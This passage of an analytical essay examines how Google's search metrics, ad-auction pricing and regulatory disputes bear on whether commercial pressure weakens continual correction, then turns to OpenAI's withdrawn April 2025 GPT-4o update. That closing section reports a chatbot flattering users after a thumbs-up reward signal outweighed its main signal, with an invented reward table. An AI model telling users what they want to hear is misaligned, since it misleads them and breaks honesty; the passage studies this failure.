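The licences could produce new competitors sooner, but they do less to make search results independent of Google's. A rival that shows Google's links for 40% of its queries will pass on whatever is wrong with them. If Google lets its results for home repairs get worse, people who switch to that rival may find the same bad pages. A rival can compete on privacy or layout from the first day, but it needs its own index and ranking before it can compete by correcting faults that Google has been slow to fix.

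The experiment on search choice also suggests that people need to try a rival before they will consider leaving Google. Data sharing and licences don't get people to try one by themselves. A phone maker could, by setting another search engine as the default on some of its devices. The new contract terms make this easier, but the phone maker would give up Google's payments on those devices.

AI assistants may get around this obstacle, because people try them for other reasons. Someone who uses an assistant to draft a letter may later ask it about a rash or a leaking tap, without having decided that Google is bad. In August 2024 Judge Mehta wrote that AI might fundamentally alter search someday, "but not anytime soon". Sharma writes that by the time Mehta chose the remedies a year later, the speed of AI's development had become a determining factor in his thinking.

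Sharma doubts that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic will take much of Google's market power without further help. Google has put AI answers into its search pages and can draw on its index and user data to improve them. It may also pay to be the default for AI services, as it does for search. Soon after the final judgment, Apple agreed to use Gemini, Google's AI model, in its Siri assistant, so people who ask Siri instead of searching may still be using Google.

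If people do leave for assistants, their leaving may not push Google to repair its ranking. Many of the first searches Google lost would probably be factual questions, which carry few ads, so the lost revenue would show up late and indirectly. Google would also have trouble telling whether people had left because its links had got worse or because they preferred a written answer to any list of links. If they preferred written answers, it would make sense for Google to move engineers from ranking to AI answers, and people who still relied on the links would wait longer for corrections.

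## Whether counts of searches measure benefit to users

People search more when a search engine answers them well, as Google's data scientists assumed, but they also search more when it answers badly. A fault at Microsoft showed how much failure can increase the number of searches.

### The Bing bug

Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), who worked at Microsoft, describe the case in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*. A bug in one of Bing's live experiments gave some users very poor results. The number of distinct queries per user went up by over 10%, and revenue per user went up by over 30%. (If someone repeats the same search within half an hour, it counts as one distinct query.)

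Bing's executives had two main long-term goals, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, and many teams had incentives to increase both. The bug made results worse, yet both measures rose. Kohavi and colleagues remark that if such short-term figures were a good guide, Bing should make its results worse on purpose.

If queries rose by exactly 10% and revenue by 30%, revenue per query rose by about 18%, so the additional searches explain only about a third of the gain. Kohavi and colleagues attribute the rest to extra ad clicks. They compare the gain to that of a shop that raises its prices and earns more at first, but then loses customers to competitors.

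The Bing bug is the best evidence for Zitron's assumption that bad results can raise revenue for a while. It conflicts with Google's 2020 experiment, in which poorer results slightly reduced revenue, but Google probably degraded its results less and gave people three months to stop bringing it questions. The bug shows that a large rise in queries can come from a failure. One bug can't establish that query counts usually rise when quality falls (a negative c in the launch model), and Google found the opposite over the range it tested.

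### Splitting the count

Kohavi and colleagues separate the monthly number of queries into three parts:

**queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session**

A session starts with a query and ends when the person has not used the search engine for 30 minutes.

Kohavi and colleagues recommend trying to raise sessions per user, because satisfied people come back more often. Bing used sessions per user as a key part of how it judged experiments. Queries per session should generally fall, since people who find an answer quickly need fewer attempts. A fall is good only if users complete the task, because someone who gives up after one search also lowers the number. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks instead of sessions, but they had no good way to identify a task. The number of users can't be used to judge an experiment, because the company decides how many people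 to put in each group. They assume that a better search engine will eventually attract more users, which such an experiment can't test.

Suppose 1,000 people each use a search engine for ten tasks a month, averaging two searches per task and completing 90% of the tasks. Then a ranking fault raises the average to 2.5 searches and lowers the completion rate to 80%. People still use the engine for all ten tasks in the first month, but by the sixth month they take one task in ten elsewhere.

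| | Before the fault | First month | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Queries per session | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total queries | 20,000 | 25,000 | 22,500 |
| Tasks completed | 9,000 | 8,000 | 7,200 |

In the sixth month, people still make 12.5% more queries than before the fault but complete 20% fewer tasks. The query total would fall below its original level only after people had taken more than a fifth of their sessions elsewhere. A team with a target for query growth would have no reason to look for the fault.

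Moulton, the Google ranking engineer, was describing this pattern when he warned that short-term and long-term usage can move in opposite directions. In posts collected by Search Engine Roundtable, he also wrote that extra searches and time spent on the same task are "a cost, not a benefit", and that Google tries to count them that way. He couldn't share the details, so outsiders can't check how well it succeeds. His remark is about how engineers evaluate search, and Google's managers can still set growth targets that don't account for this, as they nearly did in 2019 with the 2% target for commercial queries.

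### Google's semantic user needs

SUN, Google's replacement for the query count, stands for "semantic user need". Gomes told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that he and Raghavan wanted the product to grow and were looking for a measure of growth that was "always positive for users".

Software groups searches of similar meaning within one visit and counts each group as one SUN. While questioning Gomes, the government's lawyer, Dahlquist, gave the example of somebody who searches for "costume", then for "Halloween costume", and leaves. That makes two queries but one SUN. Somebody who searches for "Halloween costume" first and gets what they need makes one query and one SUN. A later search for a restaurant in Washington could be another SUN. Gomes agreed, but added that the count depends on how the system works.

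Gomes also didn't want to count daily active users, the people who use Google on a given day, because somebody who comes with one need counts as much as somebody who comes with ten. He wanted a number that would go up when people used Google for more kinds of needs, even if they made fewer queries.

In the example above, with one need per session and perfect grouping, the SUN count would stay at 10,000 in the first month and fall to 9,000 by the sixth. This is much better than a query count, which rises in both months. But the SUN count includes every need that people bring to Google, whether or not Google meets it, so it doesn't fall in the first month, when people already complete 1,000 fewer tasks.

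When Dahlquist called the SUN a proxy for the search user's experience, Gomes first agreed, then corrected himself. He said it measures how useful Google is for serving a variety of needs, which isn't quite the same as experience. Even that description slightly overstates the metric's value, because people also ask Google about things it can't help them with.

### Revenue from short searches

Dahlquist asked Gomes whether SUNs with one or two queries cover 78% of Google's revenue. Gomes said he wouldn't know. Dahlquist then showed him a Google presentation, exhibit UPX2075, with a page headed "Most of our Revenue". Gomes said he didn't remember it and had no idea who had created it or for whom. The judge admitted the presentation as a business record, but it isn't on the U.S. Department of Justice's list of posted exhibits. The 78% figure therefore comes from a lawyer's question, and the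 witness couldn't confirm it.

If the figure is right, Google doesn't make most of its money from people who search repeatedly for the same thing. That is somewhat reassuring, though a SUN with two queries can include a failed first attempt. We would also need to know how common short SUNs are. If they make up 78% of SUNs, long ones earn no more than short ones on average. If they make up 90%, long ones earn about two and a half times as much. Google might then gain when people have to keep trying, although long SUNs could also earn more because people search longer before an expensive purchase.

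### How a SUN count could mislead

The software has to infer which searches come from the same need. Somebody with a leaking tap might search for "tap dripping", find nothing useful, and try "replace ceramic cartridge". The two searches have no words in common, so the software could easily count them as two needs. Suppose it counts one follow-up search in ten as a new need. In the example, the ranking fault raises the number of follow-up searches from 10,000 to 15,000 in the first month. The SUN count then rises from 11,000 to 11,500, so the fault looks like growth. By the sixth month the count is down to 10,350, so the error is most misleading in a short test.

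The software can also make the opposite mistake and merge a search for flights to Rome with one for hotels there, which would hide real growth. It groups searches only within a visit, so somebody who gives up searching about the tap at lunchtime and tries again in the evening adds another SUN.

A page can also create needs that people didn't arrive with. The SUN guards fairly well against one of the tricks Gomes listed in his 2019 draft, placing refinements all over the page, because a narrower search for costumes should stay in the same group. It is less effective against suggestions that lead to a new subject. Someone who looks up an actor's age and then clicks on a suggested search about his house adds a SUN, whether they enjoyed reading about the house or wasted ten minutes.

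Chrome's address bar raises a similar problem. If Chrome suggests a search for a bank's name above the bank's own address, people who pick the search add a SUN on their way to a site they could have opened directly. In May 2019, Dischler asked for quick ways to get more queries from Chrome, some of which would therefore have raised SUNs too.

Google's interest in the variety of users' needs was partly commercial from the beginning. In an email of 5 February 2019 that the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) published, Thakur repeated his original proposal for the shared goal with Ads. The proposal was meant to increase commercial queries and included a metric for "diversity of user journeys", which he wanted by the end of the first quarter. The SUN resembles that metric, though it may not have grown out of the proposal. Google can reasonably want people to use it for shopping as well as homework,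 but managers under pressure for revenue could push for new shopping needs before they fixed the answers to homework questions, and the SUN count would still rise.

Search counts are also hard to interpret because many people get their answer without clicking on anything. Gomes testified that Google began to show facts and sports scores on the results page because web pages loaded slowly on early phones. A satisfied user who reads the score and leaves may generate the same record (one query, no click and one SUN) as a user who sees nothing useful and gives up. Researchers call the satisfied kind "good abandonment", and separating it from the other kind is a large part of measuring whether a search succeeded.

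### Measures closer to benefit

The most direct way to measure benefit is to watch people search and see whether they complete their task. Gomes told the judge that Google does this in labs in many parts of the world, and asks the participants what they found difficult. But lab studies are too slow and too small to test every ranking change. Human raters can judge many more changes, and a company can't raise the scores they give by making people search twice. However, the raters have to guess what somebody else needs.

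Return visits come from people with real needs, but they are probably weaker evidence of result quality for Google than for Bing, because habit and default settings may keep people using Google long after its results get worse.

Return visits also change too little for many experiments to detect. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes an alternative called SSR, which combines success after a click with a prediction of good abandonment, where users find what they need without clicking. SSR showed a statistically significant change in about 2.5 times as many experiments as sessions per user did. In a separate comparison of 12 experiments, SSR moved in the same direction as an established measure of engagement in seven and in the opposite direction in one, and the other four were inconclusive. In one test of a ranking model, clicks improved but predicted good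 abandonment declined.

According to the paper, agreement between the two measures doesn't prove that either one identifies satisfaction, because both could share the same fault. A measure that changes more often isn't necessarily more accurate, and SSR depends on a prediction about people who left without explaining why. The company that uses SSR keeps its older measures alongside it, and before interpreting a result, its specialists check how often people reworded their searches.

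A company chooses all these measures and can keep the results private. Outside researchers could survey a random sample of people soon after they searched and ask whether they found what they needed. Some people would be satisfied with a wrong answer, so the researchers should also give participants tasks with known answers. A survey of a few thousand people couldn't measure the effect of a single ranking change, but if repeated every year with the same kinds of tasks, it could detect a slow decline in search quality that the company had missed or ignored.

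### Counting searches when AI writes the answer

AI-written answers make good abandonment much more important, because people can often read what they need at the top of the page without clicking. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed a panel of users and found that about 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a written summary above the links. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages, while they clicked on a search result in 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

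The two percentages are not a fair comparison, because people who saw a summary could also click on the ordinary results below it. The study was also observational, so the searches that produced summaries may have needed fewer clicks anyway. It didn't measure how many people got a good answer. It did record whether people ended their browsing session, but they could have done so because the summary answered their question or because they had given up.

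*Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) reports a more informative test, in which Baidu, the Chinese search company, gave its AI search system to 1% of its traffic and compared it with the old one. People changed their queries 1.45% less often, and the number of daily active users rose by 1.85%. This is close to the pattern Kohavi and colleagues recommend, with fewer repeated attempts and more people coming back. Page views rose by only 1.04%, so each active user viewed about 0.8% fewer pages. If Baidu had judged the change by page views per active user, it would have looked like a small failure. Time spent also rose by 0.52%, which could mean that people found more worth reading or that the answers took longer to read.

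Google still publicly cites query growth as evidence of success. On 28 October 2026 Pichai said that AI was increasing the number of searches, including commercial ones, and that queries were growing faster than at any time in the last five years, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026). He didn't give the growth rate in his statement. People may well be searching Google more because its AI answers are good, and the Baidu test makes this more believable.

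But query counts from 2021 and 2026 measure different units. Pichai said on the earnings call that queries in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, are about three times as long as traditional ones, and that one in five involves voice, images or documents (The Free Press Journal, *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*). Somebody planning a weekend in Lisbon might once have searched separately for the weather, hotels and trams. They can now ask about all three in one long question, which reduces the count from three to one. Or they might ask about the weekend in general and then add five follow-up questions. Gadget Hacks points out that a conversation may add several queries where somebody would once have made a single search, and that all the growth figures come from Google.

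Grouping the queries into SUNs would remove some of this inflation, but conversations make the grouping harder. A follow-up such as "what about Sunday?" could be a new need, or it could be an attempt to fix an answer that covered only Saturday. Google would have to judge which it was from the conversation, and it would benefit from counting the correction as growth.

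## Where revenue goals reached the results page

Google can change its search results page to meet a revenue target without reordering the organic links. It also chooses the ads, influences their prices, lays out the page, and decides how prominently to show its own shopping, flight and hotel services. Commercial influence is best documented for the ads, because Google's staff wrote openly about it. There is least evidence of it in the organic ranking of websites that don't compete with Google.

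### How Google ranks and prices an ad

Text ads have a ranking of their own, and it also relies on a proxy for quality. The US District Court for the District of Columbia described the score that decides which ad wins, which Google calls its long-term value (LTV):

**LTV = bid × pCTR − β**

The bid is the most the advertiser will pay for a click. The predicted click-through rate, pCTR, is the software's estimate of the chance that the user will click, and Google treats it as a sign of a good ad. β (beta) is a deduction for the ads blindness that a poor ad causes.

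Suppose a running shop and a department store both want the top ad for "running shoes". The numbers are invented.

| | Bid | pCTR | β | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running shop | $4 | 10% | $0.05 | 0.35 |
| Department store | $5 | 5% | $0.05 | 0.20 |

The running shop wins although it bid less, because people are twice as likely to click on its ad. Google runs a modified second-price auction, in which the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up rather than its full bid. The running shop would have tied with the department store at a bid of $2.50, so it pays about $2.50 per click. Google earns an average of 25 cents each time it shows the ad.

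So far the arrangement suits nearly everyone. But the price depends on how close the runner-up comes, and Google can adjust that.

### The pricing controls

The court described three controls that Google used to raise prices, which Google's staff called "intentional pricing".

Squashing increases the runner-up's pCTR in the auction. If Google raises the department store's pCTR from 5% to 7%, the store's score rises to 0.30. The running shop still wins, but it now pays Google $3.50, a dollar more than before. The user sees the same ad in the same place.

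Google can also squash too hard. At 9%, the department store's score is 0.40 and it takes the top place, though people are still only half as likely to click on its ad. It pays about $4.44 a click, but because clicks are so rare, Google earns only 22 cents each time it shows the ad, less than without squashing. Google therefore does best when squashing brings the runner-up's score close to the winner's without putting the runner-up on top.

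According to its own figures, Google showed the same ads on about 95% of queries after it introduced squashing as it had before. Staff called the result "desirable" when the price per click rose, and "undesirable" when a change in the order of the ads kept the price from rising. Dischler, a Google advertising executive, testified that the main purpose was to stop a few large advertisers from winning every auction. Judge Mehta didn't accept this, because the order of the ads had hardly changed and Google had judged squashing by revenue.

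Format pricing is a charge for the extra lines and links that can appear with an ad. These formats were free at first, but in 2017 Google tested much higher prices for them on 15% of advertisers for six weeks. Half of the initial revenue gain remained after advertisers adjusted their bids. Google admitted in one internal presentation that it had "no way to say what formats should cost", and proposed in another to "follow our long term revenue focus" instead. Format pricing eventually produced about 20% of text ad revenue per thousand searches.

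In 2019 Google replaced it with a randomized auction, known as rGSP, which occasionally swaps the scores of the top two ads. Advertisers can't opt out of it. If Google swapped the two shoe sellers in one auction out of ten, the average chance of a click on the top ad would fall from 10% to 9.5%. Users would hardly notice, but the running shop would have a reason to bid more, because a large enough lead protects it from the swap. In Google's tests, the price of top ads rose by 5.91% on computers and tablets and 4.85% on phones. By February 2020 the setting was about 3.7, which the judge took to mean that the leading advertiser had to bid 370% more than the runner-up to be safe from a swap. A bid 3.7 times as high would be 270% more, so he may have overstated the gap.

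### Price rises that few people noticed

Google often raised ad prices by 5% to 15% at a time, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, and kept about half of the extra revenue in the long run. Staff considered a 10% increase safe because it was within the normal weekly variation in prices. For a larger change in 2020, they planned an 18-month rollout. When Google studied how advertisers explained changes in what they paid, 85% of the explanations were the advertisers' own actions, competition or the season.

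This matters for the argument from continual correction because Google's repairs to organic ranking often begin with a complaint, and advertisers who blame themselves for a price increase don't complain to Google.

Google also made its auctions harder to check. In the autumn of 2020 it cut rarer searches from the reports listing the queries advertisers had paid for. JPMorgan Chase estimated that the share of its keywords missing from the reports rose from 5% to 20%. Google said the change was for privacy, but some of its own staff doubted that reason. Google does not tell advertisers how it calculates an ad's rank either. According to slides shown to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, it describes an ad's quality to them only as below average, average or above average.

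Some of the increase may have happened without a decision to raise prices. In a January 2018 strategy paper filed with the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, a commenter mentioned a drift in prices and relayed a colleague's view that higher RPM, or revenue per thousand searches, was "generally viewed as something that's desired for launches". The ads staff acknowledged in the paper that they had no model for the long-term effect of small price changes. If reviewers favour launches that raise revenue, and nobody can measure the combined effect of the increases, prices can keep rising even though each launch looks reasonable.

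### Worse ads for more revenue

A higher price mostly hurts advertisers, but putting worse ads first hurts users. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Closing Statement* contains the bluntest evidence that Google did this knowingly. One slide quotes a 2018 Google document that proposed to "rank ads sub-optimally in exchange for more revenue". In a 2017 document on squashing, Google's staff had mentioned "negative user experience consequences" and weaker incentives for advertisers to improve their ads. When somebody asked in 2019 whether the randomized auction improved quality, the answer was "haven't seen that it does".

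These quotations are only a few words each, and lawyers who were trying to win chose them. The 2018 document describes a way to trade quality for revenue, but the quotation doesn't show that Google adopted it. Google did launch squashing and the randomized auction, and both sometimes put an ad first that would otherwise have come second, so the practice is well established. The damage to users was probably small for each search, since squashing changed so few pages.

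Google had tried to limit its own ad prices. In early 2018, its ads team began tracking "Excess CPC" (CPC is cost per click). Mark Israel, an economist who testified for Google, called it an attempt to measure something like a quality-adjusted price. Google paused the project and the adjustments based on it in late 2019.

Google may have dropped the measure that year because it cost money during the revenue emergency, or because the project did not work. In 2019 Google's staff wrote that they had tried to estimate each ad's value to the advertiser and its effect on ads blindness, and had been "unsuccessful" with both. A measure of excess price needs an estimate of value. The admission about blindness also qualifies Google's published research on the subject, because Google could measure what bad ads do to users on average and still be unable to price the harm into each auction.

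### A corrected measure with an uncorrected target

*Why Leaning on AQ to deliver +20% LongTerm-Rasta RPM* (2023), a document from Google's ads organization, explains in detail how a revenue target was affecting the work. AQ is the Ads Quality team, and "Rasta" evidently refers to Google's live experiments. The U.S. Department of Justice dates the document to 6 November 2018, three months before the code yellow, and its lawyers attributed it to Adam Juda, a manager in ads.

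Search ads had an annual target of 20% growth in RPM. The company had always relied on its Ads Quality team for the overwhelming majority of that growth. The author thought the team could mostly carry the company through 2019 but that relying on it after that was unrealistic.

One reason was that Google had improved its measurements. A price increase seems to raise more revenue in a short experiment than it does over time, because advertisers later lower their bids or run out of budget. Google had therefore started to discount the results, by 20% for budgets and often by 50% for advertisers' responses. If it applied both discounts, a pricing change that raised RPM by 10% in an experiment would count as a 4% increase.

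This was a sensible correction, but the target stayed at 20%. To meet it through pricing changes alone, the team would have needed changes that added up to 50% in experiments, instead of the 20% that would have been enough before. The correction therefore increased the pressure on the team. In the launch model, it could raise λ, the weight on revenue, unless somebody also lowered the target.

The author then reviewed possible sources of more revenue. Work on matching ads to searches had added less than 2% to RPM in 2018. The software for predicting clicks was already good, and if anything Google might be making too much money from it. Colleagues believed they were showing low-quality ads that they "ought not be showing" while better ones never reached the auction. They also believed there was "more juice" in getting prices right than in choosing better ads, and the author explained that getting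 prices right meant making them "higher".

Anyone with a revenue target would draw the obvious conclusion from that comparison. The team also had little reason to resist that conclusion, because the count left out the long-term gains and losses from changing the quality of what users saw. For example, a team that replaced bad ads with good ones would get no credit for the users who learned to trust ads again.

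The document also contains evidence in Google's favour. The author wrote that the team was adjusting some launches until they lost revenue, because of what it had learned about excess prices. At least in late 2018, Ads Quality was sometimes giving up money for the sake of its advertisers. The author also argued against the arrangement, but proposed that other teams share the target. A commenter suggested that Shopping and Travel take on objectives in proportion to the revenue they brought in.

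Google met its revenue goals consistently. From 2010 to 2018, revenue from google.com grew by 19% to 30% every year, and by about 20% to 23% in eight of those nine years. As growth in searches contributed less, higher RPM made up the difference. The court also found that Google used a format-pricing launch called Sugarshack to meet its revenue targets during a code yellow. For ads, there is direct evidence that Google decided what to launch and when based on revenue targets.

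### Google's defence of its prices

Google argued that advertisers were paying more for better ads. Israel pointed out that people clicked on about 10% of ads in 2011 and on over 30% in 2021. If people click more often on better ads, the ads had improved, and their quality-adjusted price might even have fallen.

The government replied that a click is worth nothing to an advertiser unless the person buys something. The US District Court for the District of Columbia thought this too dismissive and accepted that more clicks may well mean better results for advertisers. But it found the evidence for Google's claim weak, because people had also started to shop online more and to search on phones, and both would raise the number of clicks. Google's records also didn't show that it set prices by quality.

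The 2018 document gives another reason to doubt the click rate. It notes that on pages with ads, the share of clicks going to ads was "climbing ever higher", and lists this under the ads' user interface, separately from the work on predicting which ads were good. If Google makes ads larger, or harder to tell from organic links, more people click on them and the ads look better by Israel's measure, even if their quality hasn't changed.

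Even if the ads had improved, the judge thought the way Google set prices showed market power. He imagined an ad worth $10 to an advertiser, which an ordinary auction sells for $5. Google adjusts the auction until the price approaches $9. It couldn't do that if a strong rival could offer a similar ad for $7. In 2017 Google's staff observed something similar in Japan, where advertisers split their budgets between Google and Yahoo Japan, which reduced the pressure in Google's auctions.

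### Ad load and layout

Google caps the number of text ads on a page, but several other decisions affect how many ads people see. One is how loosely it matches ads to searches. Since 2012 it has gradually extended advertisers' keywords to misspellings, synonyms and searches with the same implied meaning. When Google first included misspellings, advertisers who accounted for about 25% of ad revenue opted out, and in 2014 Google removed the choice to do so. Broader matching saves advertisers from having to guess every phrase a customer might type. It also puts more bidders into each auction, which raises prices, and it can put ads on searches that had none.

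Google has also relaxed its limits on showing the same advertiser more than once on a page. It runs a separate auction for each place on the page where ads appear, and until 2025 it generally restricted an advertiser to one of them. In *Improving Search ads relevance lower down the page* (2025), Google justified the change by saying that users often scrolled past the top results, looked further down and then went back up, so it wanted more relevant ads at the bottom. That benefit is plausible, but letting an advertiser compete in two auctions adds a bidder to one of them, so Google would have had a commercial reason to make the change even if users hadn't cared.

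The phone redesign of 2019 is harder to judge. On 22 May that year, Google announced a new results page for phones that put each website's icon and name above its organic link. A black "Ad" replaced the green outlined label on ads and appeared where organic results had an icon, so the two kinds of result had nearly the same layout. When Google brought a similar design to desktop computers in January 2020, so many people complained about the resemblance that it began testing other placements for the icons. In 2022 it changed the label on phones from "Ad" to "Sponsored".

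The announcement came nineteen days after Dischler's email about a new phone layout. Search and Ads were speeding up its release in a quarter when Ads needed the revenue. He was probably referring to this redesign, though he didn't name it. If so, the revenue plan influenced when people got the new page. Icons help people recognize a website, and a designer might want every result to follow the same pattern, so the timing doesn't show that anyone blurred the difference between ads and results on purpose.

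An experiment could help separate the motives. Google could have shown the old and new labels to different users and asked each, after a click, whether they had chosen an ad. If more people got it wrong with the new label, some of the additional revenue came from mistakes. Google had the means to run this test, but no such result came out at the trial.

### Google's own services

Google's shopping, flight and hotel pages compete with websites that Google ranks. Price-comparison sites also compete with Google for shops' advertising money. Google's commercial interest in this competition could affect organic results even if the ads team isn't involved.

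In August 2012, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finished a report on this and other complaints against Google. The Wall Street Journal published part of it in 2015, after the agency had released it by mistake. According to the staff, Google displayed its own services prominently while demoting comparison shopping sites. Google first tried a broad demotion, but its human raters objected because they liked the comparison sites. It changed the raters' instructions during the testing and eventually launched a narrower demotion, which it presented as a way to make results more diverse.

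This comes closer than anything in the 2019 emails to showing that a commercial interest influenced how a search engine corrected its ranking. After the raters gave an answer the company didn't want, the company, which had a competing service, changed the question it asked them.

There can be good reasons to change the question raters are asked. Suppose four of the ten results for "digital camera" are comparison sites with much the same prices. Raters may like all four when they judge each site separately, but prefer to replace two of them with a review and a shop when they judge the whole results page. Asking about the whole page is arguably better. The raters' first reaction also led Google to give up the broad demotion. But a company that keeps changing the test after its proposal fails can eventually get almost any proposal through, and an outsider who sees only the final scores wouldn't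 know that the test had changed.

The Federal Trade Commission's staff recommended suing Google on other grounds, but not for favouring its own services. In January 2013 the commissioners voted unanimously to close the part of the inquiry about search bias. They concluded that Google had mainly been trying to improve its results, and that any harm to competitors was incidental. So the agency that saw the most evidence thought the benefit to users was real, or at least that it couldn't prove otherwise.

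The European Commission reached a different conclusion about much of the same conduct. In June 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison shopping service. Google's ranking rules demoted rival services so far that even the highest-ranked one appeared, on average, on the fourth page of results. Google didn't apply these rules to its own service, which appeared at or near the top. The EU's General Court upheld the fine in 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal on 10 September 2024.

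The two outcomes conflict less than they appear to, because the FTC asked whether the changes could have been good for users, while the European case was decided on the difference in treatment. A rule that demotes thin comparison pages may well help users, but Google exempted its own service from it. The exemption matters more to the argument about correction, because Google would have had no reason to spare its own pages if it had trusted the rule as a test of quality.

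Europe has since adopted a stricter law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which forbids large search engines to rank their own services more favourably. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* (2026), dated 23 July, finds that Google still does this with its services for shopping, flights, trains and lodging, among others. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, counts nine services and dates the breach from March 2024. The finding doesn't cover AI Overviews. The fine was €460 million, or 0.13% of the turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The law allows fines of up to 10% of turnover.

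Google says obeying the decision will make search worse. According to Engadget's *Google will 'degrade' Search in Europe to avoid EU fines*, the company plans to show one specialized search engine prominently at the top, two others in less detail, and below them a row of hotels, airlines or restaurants without features such as live prices. Nick Fox, now a senior vice-president, who had argued with the Ads team over growth targets in 2019, said the changes would favour online intermediaries "at the expense of local businesses". Google also said its earlier changes under the law had cut free direct-booking traffic to European businesses by 30%.

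Google may be right that the new page is less useful to travellers who want to book directly with a hotel. A ban on favouritism can apply even when the favoured service is good. The European decisions establish that Google ranked its own services by different rules, but not how much users lost as a result, if anything.

### The ranking of everyone else

For organic results that don't compete with a Google service, nobody has published an instruction to change the ranking for money, or a test showing that Google launched a ranking because it earned more. That absence is some evidence in Google's favour, given how frankly its staff wrote about ad prices. But the lawyers at the trial weren't looking for such documents. A group of states had alleged that Google disadvantaged specialized search services such as travel sites, and the judge dismissed that claim before the trial because the states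 hadn't shown harm to competition in the markets at issue. The lawyers then concentrated on default contracts and ads.

In November 2025, the European Commission opened an inquiry into Google's anti-spam rule against "site reputation abuse". For example, a respected newspaper might let a marketing firm run a page of discount codes on its website. The page ranks well because Google trusts the newspaper, though the newspaper's journalists had nothing to do with it. Google treats this as a way of exploiting its page-quality signals, and its staff can demote such pages by hand, which Google calls a manual action. Google introduced the policy in March 2024 and updated it in November 2024, according to Search Engine Land's *EU investigating Google over site reputation abuse policy*.

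Google's anti-spam policy can be seen as an ordinary repair under Goodhart's law. A site's reputation used to indicate that its pages were good, but publishers began to rent that reputation out. Publishers need this income, and JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) quotes the European Commission's view that the policy appeared to affect "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites". ActMeraki, a German media company, had complained about the policy in April 2025. Publishers argued that it cost them revenue and distorted competition.

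Google called the investigation "misguided" and "without merit", according to The Current, and defended the policy as part of its work against spam. The published accounts of the inquiry contain no evidence that Google adopted the policy to sell more ads. That motive is conceivable, though, because a shop that can't reach customers through a newspaper's discount page may buy a search ad instead. It is hard to tell the two motives apart from outside, since Google would demote the same discount pages whether it wanted to protect its users or its ad sales.

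The inquiry has already changed what Europeans see. Reuters' *Google offers changes to Search spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026) reported that Google offered to modify the policy in May 2026. In late August Google went further and announced that from 30 August its manual actions under the policy would no longer affect results for users in the European Economic Area, while the policy would stay the same elsewhere. Mint's *Google changes Europe spam policy as EU fine could reach 10%* reported that a Commission spokesman welcomed the change and said the Commission would monitor how Google applied the revised policy. He didn't announce that the inquiry was closed.

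Google withdrew a correction it had defended as good for users, because a regulator suspected it was unfair. If the policy did keep junk out of the results, European users now see more of it. A company whose motives are in doubt can lose the authority to make useful corrections as well as harmful ones.

The split makes it possible to check who was right. Rijo (2026) points out in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* that the same page can now rank in Berlin and disappear from results in Boston. Independent raters could compare results for the same queries with and without the demoted pages, using instructions written before anyone saw the answers. The policy would look like a mistake or worse if they preferred the European results, and Google's account would be much more credible if they preferred the American ones.

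### What the separation covered

Dischler testified that data from the ads team stay out of the organic ranking. Nothing in the court's findings or the European cases contradicts this, so the separation seems to have held in that narrow sense.

The separation between organic ranking and ad revenue never applied to the ranking of ads, where Google could trade quality for revenue and sometimes did. It didn't cover the page layout either, because the search and ads groups build the page together. A user who has to scroll past four ads gets less benefit from a good organic ranking, even if engineers have protected that ranking from revenue goals.

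Keeping ad data from Google's ranking engineers would not have prevented what the FTC staff described. To demote comparison shopping sites, people at Google only had to decide that these sites were a quality problem and change what the raters were asked. They may have sincerely believed that they were improving the results. An auditor who searched the ranking system for advertising signals would have found nothing wrong. To judge the change, the auditor would have needed the earlier rater instructions, the scores from the failed tests, and the reasons people gave for trying again.

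## AI developers correcting their own systems under commercial pressure

Companies that build AI chatbots also use proxies to correct their products, and they also need to make money from them. They train a model on some proxies for helpfulness, test it on others, and change both when they find a failure. Each company also decides when to release its own corrections. If commercial pressure weakens the argument from continual correction in search, it could do the same here. The fullest public record of such a correction comes from April 2025, when OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users and withdrew it within days.

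### How OpenAI corrects a chatbot

OpenAI described its training method a week after the release, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on good replies written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Each signal is a proxy, and OpenAI has to choose how much weight to give it.

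OpenAI's engineers often test many small changes separately and then combine them into one candidate model. The candidate goes through safety tests and automated tests that OpenAI treats as a proxy for usefulness. Experienced staff also talk to it at length in what they call a "vibe check". OpenAI then gives it to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies, and how much they use it before deciding whether to launch it.

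This is close to Google's procedure, but a chatbot is harder to repair than a ranking built from separate, hand-crafted signals, because a reward signal can change how a model behaves on every subject. Even after investigating, OpenAI could say only that certain changes "may have played a part" in what went wrong.

### The flattering update

The April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new signal was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

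An invented example shows how changes that look harmless one at a time can do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on users' ratings, each reply earns

**reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user rating**

| Weight on user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
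| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
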